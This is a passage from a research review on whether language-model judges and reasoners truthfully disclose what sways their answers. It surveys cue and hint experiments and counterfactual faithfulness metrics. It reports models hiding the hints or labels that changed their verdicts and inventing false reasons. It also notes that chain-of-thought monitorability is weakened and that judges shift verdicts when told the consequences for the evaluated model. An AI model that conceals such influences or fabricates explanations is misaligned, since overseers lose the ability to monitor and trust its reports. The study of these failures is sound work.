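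The average effect on scores is smaller for newer and larger judges, but it is not zero. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document from ChatGPT", and repeated each request 152 times. Including a language model's name in the filename changed the average score by −0.09 for GPT, +0.12 for Claude and −0.20 for Gemini, compared with no name or a human name. All three 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

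Effects on individual documents were larger than these averages. Claude Sonnet scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Across all four documents, the average effect was only −0.10. Comparisons of totals miss this cancellation, which Popov could detect because he ran each document many times. In a second study with 90 texts written by language models, he estimated that only about 18% of the variance in Sonnet's label effects was consistent across texts, compared with 63% or 64% for the other two judges.

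The effect also depended on how the judge received the file. With the filename in the prompt, crediting Claude raised Sonnet's score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a different software setup with the same text in the prompt, the scores were 5.57 and 5.58. A judge may therefore pass a cue test in one setting and fail it in another. Popov asked only for a number, so his experiments test equation 3 but not equation 4.

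Cues can also be about the consequences of a verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues kept 1,520 responses fixed and told the judge how its verdicts would affect the continued operation of the model it was evaluating. They report that this systematically distorted its assessments, a problem that an audit limited to source labels would not have found.

### Who decides what counts as evidence

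These tests all assume that everyone agrees on which information is a cue. Tapwal and colleagues are inconsistent about length, which they count as evidence in their definitions but as a cue in their verbosity test, where they pad one summary. In their confidence test, they make one summary's tone more assertive without changing the facts.

With the direct-verdict prompt, each change shifted 4% to 11% of verdicts toward the altered summary. The language of the explanations matched the cue in 30% to 55% of cases for verbosity and 48% to 67% for confidence. The anchoring ratios were between 0.35 and 0.70. Without ties, the ratio would be practically 0 or 1, so either the judges started declaring ties in these tests or the paper calculated the ratio differently.

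Both tests change the text, so if the evidence X is the whole text, neither test keeps it fixed and Equations 3 and 4 don't apply. They apply only if someone first decides that padding and tone don't belong in X. Even then, "no change" may be the wrong standard. Two of the paper's judging prompts list conciseness as a criterion, which padding reduces. A good judge using that criterion should sometimes change its verdict to disfavor the padded summary, and one that never did would be ignoring evidence. Tone can be evidence too. A summary that changes the source's "the treatment may help" to "the treatment helps" is more confident but less accurate.

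*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 generally preferred longer answers to the same question, but noted that this didn't prove bias, because the longer answers might have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations with a pair of tests, one in which the longer answer is mostly filler and one in which the longer answer is better because the shorter one is a truncated version of it. Three of its judges favoured the filler, by 0.24 to 0.44 on its scale, and also chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A Claude model leaned slightly against the filler, at −0.12, and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. This design tests whether a judge prefers a longer answer because it is better, whereas a test of pure invariance would penalize any response to length.

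The wider literature hasn't settled which features count as cues either. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often call correlations "spurious" without defining the term. Veitch and colleagues usefully point out that invariance is a condition on a model's prediction, but that people decide what the prediction should be invariant to by imagining how the *true* answer would respond. By this standard, a label is a cue if changing it would leave the correct verdict the same. People mostly agree on the true sentiment of a review, but for "better overall", someone has to specify what makes a summary better before the test can begin.

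A source label seems the clearest case of a non-evidential cue, since changing it can't improve a summary, but it can still be informative. Language-model summaries beat extractive ones almost every time in the original comparisons, so a judge that can't tell which of two summaries is better would have good reason to guess the one labelled as a language model's. A date of 1950 is also a reasonable ground for doubting an answer about medicine. Treating such labels as non-evidential is a rule about how the judge should reach its verdict, which is sensible when the purpose is to assess the text itself. The rule is most defensible when the judge has everything it needs to check the text, for example when the source document is in the prompt. When the judge can't check a claim, the test's designer has to decide whether the judge may rely on who made it, and that decision determines which verdicts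 count as anchored.

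## The view that a faithful judge must disclose what swayed it

A judge that prefers an answer because it is labeled 2025 rather than 1950 fails Tapwal and colleagues' cue-invariance test, whatever reason it gives. On the disclosure view, its explanation is faithful if it states that the date decided the verdict. A reader who thinks dates are irrelevant can then discard the verdict. If the judge instead praises the winner's clarity and leaves out the date, the reader won't learn from the explanation that the date mattered.

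In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful judge either ignores irrelevant cues or attributes a changed verdict to the cue that changed it. A judge that ignores a cue, such as the date, therefore has nothing to disclose. To test a judge, an experimenter inserts a cue, checks whether the verdict changes, and looks for the cue in the explanation.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

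The method comes from experiments on question-answering models, starting with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). In that study, whose design is summarized in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues biased prompts toward particular answers, for instance by arranging the worked examples' answers in a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

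In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

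Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered once without a hint and once with each hint, and a case counted only if the model switched to the hinted wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer taken from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim about their own earlier answer.

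DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition can change the rate substantially. Young's main classifier was a language model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and used language models only where it found none. For hints that cited a professor, the main classifier gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%.

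Where the acknowledgement appears also matters. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The prompt asked only for a choice among four options, so short final answers may partly explain the gap. But a judge's stated reason is part of its final answer, and many users never see the reasoning trace.

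Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they selected 60 science questions it answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, then planted a wrong answer in a tag beside each question. All eleven models gave the planted answer more often with the tag than without it. They measured concealment as the share of questions on which a model gave the planted answer without acknowledging the tag, minus the share on which it gave that answer with no tag present. The result ranged from 0.03 for two open-weight models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

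How often a model followed hints didn't predict how often it concealed them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the planted answer most often but was in the middle of the range for concealment. GPT-5.5 concealed hints the most, although it was only moderately susceptible to them.

In a harder version, models had to do a small calculation to find the planted answer, and most of them rarely followed it without showing the calculation. A label on a judged text requires no calculation, so it is more like the easy hints, which models can follow without mentioning them.

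### Two experiments with judges

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of answers or stories. The prompt showed both texts, followed by a sentence about each, such as a statement that Response 2 was written recently, in 2025. The judge had to give its choice first and then briefly explain why that response was better.

Swapping the dates cut how often GPT-4o chose the first factual answer from 72% to 42%, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Swapping source labels had a smaller effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were reversed. The cue acknowledgement rate, the share of explanations that mention the cue, was zero in all 34 conditions of 100 comparisons each.

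*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the experiment to six judges and six kinds of cue: source, date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written for laypeople, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The table gives the LitBench results for three of the cues. Each cell gives the verdict shift toward the new, human or educated label, in percentage points, followed by the percentage of explanations that mention the cue.

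| Judge | New over old | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Only two judges disclosed more in their explanations on factual questions. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, with shifts of 37 and 32 points. They mentioned education in 58% and 76%, respectively. The other four judges never mentioned the date and mentioned education in at most 7% of explanations. No judge mentioned the source in more than 2%.

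Across all judges and cues, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. On average, judges acknowledged the cue 2% of the time for stories and 10% for factual answers. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on hidden shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. It may also be that a date or an education sounds like a respectable reason to trust a factual answer but an odd reason to prefer a story.

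The second experiment adds little independent evidence about GPT-4o. Its published shifts match those in *The Silent Judge* for eight of the nine comparisons the papers share, so the later paper may reuse the earlier runs or repeat them on the same pairs.

The prompt may also have discouraged the judge from mentioning a recent date. The judge had to explain why the chosen response was better and, for factual answers, to consider correctness and clarity. A recent date doesn't make the text better, so a judge could follow these instructions without mentioning it. Asking what had influenced the choice would be a fairer test of disclosure.

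### Counting changed verdicts

Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but calculate it as the difference between the first response's two selection rates. For GPT-4o and dates, this is 72 − 42 = 30 points. The two quantities are equal only if every flip goes in the same direction.

Suppose that, among N pairs, a verdicts move toward the favoured label and b move away from it. The proportion of flips is (a + b)/N, but the published figure is (a − b)/N. GPT-4o's 30 points could come from 30 flips toward the new label and none away from it, or from 58 toward and 28 away. The published selection rates are compatible with any even number of flips from 30 to 86.

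The net difference is the right measure of average preference, but the number of flips matters more for disclosure, because each changed verdict needs an explanation. This distinction is especially important for the gender labels, which produced a net shift in verdicts of no more than 6 points in either direction. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender, but flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

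Small shifts may also be noise. On factual questions, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 7 points in 100 pairs between human and unknown sources. If only seven verdicts changed, all in the same direction, chance would produce a result that one-sided less than 2% of the time. If 13 moved one way and 6 the other, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time. A reader can't tell from the two selection rates which of these happened. GPT-4o's 30-point shift for dates is less likely to be noise, since even a split of 58 to 28 would be very unlikely by chance.

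Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use a better measure. They compare verdicts pair by pair and send each original prompt twice to measure the noise floor. Their measure of bias is

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition.

On one of their datasets, repetition alone changed 4.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 9.3% of Claude Haiku 5.5's. They report 95% confidence intervals and call a judge biased only if the lower end is above 5 percentage points.

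By this standard, none of the five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was biased by the order of the answers, by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or by a famous model's name on the worse answer. The prompt told the judges to ignore order and names, which may have helped. The judges did react to emotional rewriting and to invented citations, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't examine whether the judges' written explanations mentioned any of the cues. Their results are a reason not to assume that newer judges shift as much as Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B did, but they don't show whether newer judges disclose the cues that do sway them.

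### Which explanations should mention the cue

Under the disclosure view, a judge needs to mention a cue only when the cue changed its verdict, but both judge experiments report the rate of acknowledgement across all explanations. Young counts only the answers that changed, which is closer to what the view requires, although some of them may have changed by chance.

This choice doesn't affect an average of zero, because if no explanation mentions the date, no explanation of a swayed verdict does either. The result for Qwen3 and education on stories is also fairly secure. A 74-point shift in 100 pairs requires at least 74 pairs with changed verdicts, and in each of them the labels must have decided the verdict in at least one of the two label orders. At least 74 explanations should therefore mention education. Only 26 of the 200 explanations (13%) do. Even if all 26 accompanied swayed verdicts,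 at least 48 explanations of swayed verdicts omitted the cause.

High average rates of acknowledgement are harder to interpret. Of Gemma's 200 explanations of factual verdicts, 92 (46%) mentioned the date. Its 37-point shift implies that the date swayed at least 37 verdicts. The explanations of those verdicts might all mention the date, or all 92 mentions might be in explanations of verdicts that the date didn't affect. An experimenter could settle this by adding a run without labels and reporting acknowledgement separately for verdicts that changed and those that didn't.

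A mention also isn't evidence that the cue had any effect. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only −3 points. Gemma mentioned ethnicity in 25%, with a net shift of zero. The net shift can't show whether these judges noted the label and then ignored it, or whether the labels changed verdicts in both directions.

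The papers also define acknowledgement differently, which adds to the uncertainty. *The Silent Judge* requires an explanation to mention the cue as a reason for the verdict, while *The Judge Who Never Admits* describes counting any explicit reference to it. Dhoot and colleagues found a large gap between these standards. In the final version of OLMo 3, 76% of the responses they classed as concealing the planted answer's influence still named the planted information in their reasoning. A keyword search would have counted these as acknowledgements. Some relied on an accompanying "success rate" instead of the planted answer.

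A judge could also score 100% by ending every explanation with a note that author labels may have influenced it. The note would be true of only some verdicts, and a reader couldn't tell which. Disclosure is informative only if the judge mentions the cue more often when it changed the verdict than when it didn't.

### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

The main objection to the disclosure view is that an explanation can omit a cause without containing anything false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments fail to distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they note that any explanation must leave things out, and they conclude that omitting a hint doesn't by itself make the remaining reasons unfaithful.

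They support this with several experiments on question answering. In one, they took reasoning that failed the disclosure test and replaced it with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so at least some of the reasoning had contributed to the answer despite leaving out the hint.

In another experiment, they generated many responses to each hinted question and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint attributed to a professor, this probability rose with k and was close to 0.9 at 16 responses. They take this increase as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out.

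This is weak support for the reliability of explanations. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. A reader who sees one response would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava recognize that their measure may seem to select favourable responses, but reply that if disclosure were random, the probability should rise for every kind of hint, and it barely rose for two other kinds in the smaller models. But it would also barely rise if models mentioned those hints at random but extremely rarely, so the experiment doesn't rule out random disclosure.

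Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates the effect that a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect it has directly. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and reasoning c, with the subscript h marking versions that include the hint or were written in its presence. Then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

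The indirect effect is the change in the model's answer that remains when the model sees the original question with reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence. For the professor hint, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three smaller models, even though it never mentioned the professor.

This defence doesn't apply to the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiments, because they gave their explanations after the verdict, so the label couldn't have influenced the verdict through the explanation. The defence is stronger for a judge that explains first, but it establishes only that the stated argument played a part in the verdict. A reader still wouldn't know that the label had slanted that argument.

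Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, present evidence that models also state false causes. They inserted a thought into the reasoning of three open-weight models as the models wrote lists. For a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, one inserted thought was that Einstein should be left out because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. In a more extreme version, the reason was hatred of humans. The models included the expected item in over 99% of lists written without an inserted thought, but in only 7% to 44% of lists written with one, depending on the model and the thought.

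Hao and colleagues then asked directly why the item was missing. The table gives the percentage of replies that disclosed the inserted reason.

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 |

The other replies usually invented a reason for the change, such as a wish to cover diverse fields, which goes beyond omitting the real one. This also weakens the excuse that judges stay silent only because nobody asks what influenced them.

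The rates probably understate disclosure somewhat. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and accepted it as the model's own. They also describe asking the question after all 30,000 lists, but DeepSeek-R1 still included the expected item in 26% of lists after the extreme thought and 44% after the plausible one, so those lists had no omission to explain. Excluding such lists would still leave the lowest rates low, since Qwen3-8B left out the item over 90% of the time under the extreme thought and disclosed the reason in 1% of replies.

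Training can affect whether a model omits a cause or invents another. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed that the planted one was different, and openly chose the planted one anyway. After further training on preferences between responses, it followed the planted answer in 15% of responses, down from 19%, but concealment among those responses rose from 0.43 to 0.57. It tended to construct a new argument for the planted answer and present it as its own insight. The result comes from one family of models, but it suggests that preference training can make explanations less candid even as it makes answers more robust.

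Distinguishing omission from misstatement is useful, but a judge that omits the decisive factor still gives an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a judge always chooses the answer with the newer date and explains each time that its choice is clearer. Tapwal and colleagues' verbal definition requires an explanation to cite exactly the features that determined the verdict, so this one fails. It leaves out part of the cause if clarity also helped, and states a false cause if it didn't. The label swap shows that the difference in clarity wasn't enough to settle the verdict, but an experimenter has to change the clarity of the answers to find out whether it contributed at all.

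## The view that stated reasons must match measured influence

On this view, an explanation is faithful if it cites the features that change the decision when an experimenter alters them. It is unfaithful if it cites a feature that makes no difference or leaves out one that does.

The judge that chose by length but gave coverage as its reason satisfied both conditional invariance and cue invariance. It fails the requirement that stated reasons match measured influence, because changing coverage alone would not change its verdict.

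In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent, compassionate man of 54, and the other was a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never cited gender.

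Judging by the same numbers, the cited factors seem to have had little combined effect. The 26-year-old won 74% of the time as a woman and 30% as a man, a difference of 44 points. The average of the two is 52%, so age, traits, skills and the order of the candidates together moved the choice only two points from an even split. Age could have favoured one candidate and skills the other by similar amounts, but checking this would require editing each factor separately.

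### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) introduced an automatic version of this comparison, the counterfactual test. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess et al., 2025) describes the procedure and applies it to 75 models. A model classifies a text, then the experimenter inserts a word and runs the model again. If the word changes the answer but the new explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

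In one example, Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building. Asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors, the model gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text didn't show whether he was. When the text said "greyish building" instead of "building", the model gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and didn't mention the colour.

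For each insertion, let I be 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Let E be 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention:

CT = sum of (E × I) / sum of I.

A model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input in every explanation. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test:

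CCT = correlation between E and T.

T is the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. For "greyish", T is 0.94. The score is positive only if the model mentions influential words more often than others, so mentioning words regardless of their influence does not raise the score. Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 models on three tasks and found that their explanations mentioned influential words more often. The association was stronger in larger models but varied a good deal by task.

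### Rare causes and long explanations

The later study simplifies the test by correlating E with I, which requires only the model's answers, not its probabilities. This version, the phi-CCT, accounts for 92% of the variance in CCT scores across the study's settings, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test.

Correlation has its own weakness, which is that most random insertions change nothing. On one commonsense task, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's answer. Let t be the share of influential words that explanations mention, f the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and k the ratio of influential to uninfluential words. Then

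phi-CCT = √k × (t − f) / √[(kt + f) × (k(1 − t) + 1 − f)].

The table applies this formula to two invented styles of explanation.

| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Score if 1.4% of insertions matter | Score if 50% matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brief | 50% | 5% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| thorough | 90% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.61 |

The thorough style reports far more of the real causes, but it scores lower when causes are rare, because nearly all the words it mentions are then irrelevant. Ranking the two styles by correlation would give opposite results depending on which words the experimenter inserted.

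Siegel and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called F-AUROC that avoids this defect. They ask a model for explanations under five length instructions, plot t against f for each, and take the area under the curve. The result is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they track it perfectly. A model that could produce both invented styles would score 0.85 whether influential insertions were rare or common.

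The tests covered models from 13 families on three language tasks, with 20,000 insertions per task. Larger models within a family had higher F-AUROC, and every measure rose with accuracy on the task. The evidence is broad, but it concerns a narrow skill. The test counts a mention of the inserted word as a correct report even if the explanation doesn't claim that the word mattered. It also doesn't check the rest of the explanation. In the "greyish" example, nobody tested whether sweeping the ground influenced the answer.

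Word insertion is also poorly suited to judges, because a judge's explanation seldom quotes the word that influenced the verdict. It instead cites a quality, such as one summary's better coverage, that isn't a word in the summary.

### Comparing concepts instead of words

Matton and colleagues' full method works with concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders. It has six steps:

1. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, lists the distinct concepts in a question. It also notes each concept's current value, suggests alternatives, and assigns the concept to a broader category.
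2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to replace or remove one concept and leave everything else the same.
3. The model under study answers the original question and each rewritten one 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The experimenters estimate how far each rewrite moved the distribution of answers. The average over rewrites is the concept's causal effect.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they imply that the concept influenced the answer. This rate is the explanation-implied effect.
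6. The experimenters correlate the two effects across the concepts in the question. A correlation of 1 means that explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence.

The causal effect in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With P for the original answer probabilities and P′ for those after a rewrite, it is

sum over answers y of P′(y) × log [P′(y) / P(y)].

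For the nursing question, the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.74 under P, and 0.70 and 0.30 under P′, after the swap. The divergence is about 0.42 using natural logarithms, but the explanation implies that gender has no effect.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of these probabilities, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. This makes the estimates less noisy but pulls the estimated effect of an unusual concept toward those of the other concepts in its category.

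They applied the method to 30 questions that can elicit social stereotypes from models. In one, a low-income man at a bake sale asks for help with measurements while a rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the model must say which man is generally incompetent or answer that this can't be determined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
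| what each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| what they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| which man was rich | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had little effect, and never their wealth, which had the largest effect. It scored −0.34. GPT-3.5's explanations also left out wealth, whose effect was three-quarters as large as that of the tasks, but it scored 0.72. With only three concepts, one correct citation can outweigh a serious omission in the score, so the table is more informative.

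Different edits revealed different hidden influences. Both GPT models nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the experimenters removed the information about wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, both models often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity. Swapping the men's wealth instead revealed a bias in GPT-3.5, which was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was rich.

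Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the study doesn't establish that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful. On medical exam questions the scores were lower, from 0.30 to 0.50.

The prompt may affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model does. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to GPT-4.1-mini on 20 stereotype questions. The model scored 0.61 when it reasoned step by step without worked examples, 0.42 when it explained its answer afterwards, and 0.25 when the experimenters scored the answer's explanation separately from the reasoning before it. They conclude that prompting strongly affects faithfulness, but even the intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap.

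The method can still have incomplete factor lists and unnatural edits, since GPT-4o supplies both. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, as length and coverage are in summaries.

### When the factors are known in advance

An experimenter who builds the inputs from separate parts doesn't have to guess at the list. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) did this for two tasks. In one, a model read a synthetic client profile with 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it acted as a judge and rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four segments from eight risk categories, such as profanity, jailbreak attempts and requests for illegal advice. Each task had 100 inputs.

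The model had to name, in order, the three factors that most influenced its decision, using a fixed list of names. Pawar and colleagues then measured each factor's influence with two scores:

- The necessity score is the share of trials in which changing only that factor changes the decision.
- The sufficiency score is the share of trials in which the decision stays the same when only that factor remains and the experimenter removes or masks the others.

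The necessity edit replaced a client field with the most different valid value, or deleted a segment of a prompt. The sufficiency edit kept the list of advisors or the ordinary request in place, so a factor counts as sufficient only in that setting. Each score came from three trials at temperature 0, and any change in the recommended advisor counted, as did a change of even one point in the risk rating.

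| Average over eight models | Choosing an advisor | Rating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Stronger factor left uncited, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Stronger factor left uncited, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations compare only the order of the three cited factors. If there are no ties, an explanation that swapped two adjacent factors would score 0.5, and three of the four averages are below that. The averages also hide large differences between models. For risk ratings and necessity, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.014 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.711. The "eight models" are five distinct models, because GPT-5.4 is counted once at each of four levels of reasoning effort, so it makes up half of every average.

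The lower half of the table gives the share of responses in which some uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one. Picking three of the 18 fields at random would give a rate of about 99.9% if no scores were tied, so a rate of 58% is less poor than it looks. Ties are likely because three trials allow only a few possible scores, and they lower the rate because a tie doesn't count as an omission. Noise raises the rate because the comparison is between the highest of 15 uncited scores and the lowest of three cited ones. The rate shows that the cited factors are often not the top three, but measuring how much better than chance they are would require a baseline that accounts for both ties and noise.

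The rates for risk ratings are lower partly because, when a prompt contains three risk segments and the model cites all three, it has nothing left to omit. Even so, the models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the ratings more. Someone who monitored the system by counting cited reasons would be misled about what drove its ratings.

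More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which fields to cite. As reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of advisor recommendations that omitted a more sufficient field fell from 76% to 40%. The order of the cited fields improved less steadily. Its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

### How much the edit matters

A necessity score depends on what the experimenter changes the factor to. For two Claude models choosing advisors, replacing a field with its most different value changed the recommendation 61.5% of the time for the first-cited field, 43.8% for the second and 32.2% for the third. When the field was replaced with "unknown", the rates were 53.1%, 33.5% and 25.4%. The rates differ but the order is the same, which is better evidence that the scores can rank factors than that they measure amounts of influence.

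For risk ratings, the order in which the judge cited categories no longer predicted their influence when the changes were small. Pawar and colleagues replaced a risk segment with another expression of the same category, such as one jailbreak attempt with another. The rating changed 31.1%, 33.1% and 30.7% of the time for the first, second and third cited categories. When they replaced a segment from the first-cited category with one from a contrasting category, the rating changed 70.6% of the time.

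Pawar and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger edits give higher scores. It also casts doubt on the scores, because the rating moved in almost a third of trials even though the category named in the explanation was still present after the small change. The new segment may have been more or less severe, or the judge may have reacted to its wording. Either way, "jailbreak attempt" was too coarse a description of what the rating depended on. In the main experiment, deleting the third-cited category changed the rating only 22.4% of the time, averaged over all eight models. A score that low could come from sensitivity to wording alone. Subtracting the rate of change under rewording, as Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the rate under repetition for cues, would give a more trustworthy score.

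### Why necessity and sufficiency disagree

The necessity and sufficiency scores often ranked the same three factors differently. Their average correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models for advisors and from 0.38 to 0.87 for risk ratings.

Measurement noise explains some of this, but the scores can disagree even without noise. For example, suppose summary A has both a conclusion and a clear structure. The earlier judge chooses A for having either feature, while another judge requires both.

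| The judge chooses A if A has | Necessity of the conclusion | Sufficiency of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| a conclusion or a clear structure | 0 | 1 |
| a conclusion and a clear structure | 1 | 0 |

If either feature is enough for the verdict, removing the conclusion changes nothing, and keeping only the conclusion preserves the verdict. If the judge requires both features, removing the conclusion changes the verdict, and so does keeping only the conclusion. In both cases, an explanation that cites the conclusion is right by one score and wrong by the other, even though it names a feature the judge used.

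Pawar and colleagues told the models to consider both whether changing a factor's value would change the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine it, but asked for a single ranking. When the two scores rank the factors differently, no single ranking can match both. Some of the shortfall in the correlations therefore comes from the prompt rather than the models.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* examines what this difference means for someone who acts on an explanation. A family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the assets exceeded the limit. That reason is sufficient for the denial but not necessary, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be denied again because of the home.

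The paper calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if changing the features it cites, without changing what the person asked for, can reverse the decision. Because these decisions followed written rules, the property can be computed exactly from the cited features. To pass, an explanation must cite at least one changeable feature from every independent reason for the denial. An explanation that cited every feature would always pass, much as one that copied the input would pass the counterfactual test, so the paper also reports how many of the cited features belonged to a real reason.

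Across 20 models, 37% of the explanations that fully covered one true reason still left the person denied after following the advice. When a denial had a single reason, citing a correct reason predicted well whether the advice would work, with an AUROC of 0.93 for small open models, but when it had several, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The most advanced models did much better, giving workable reasons in 92% to 99% of denials with several reasons.

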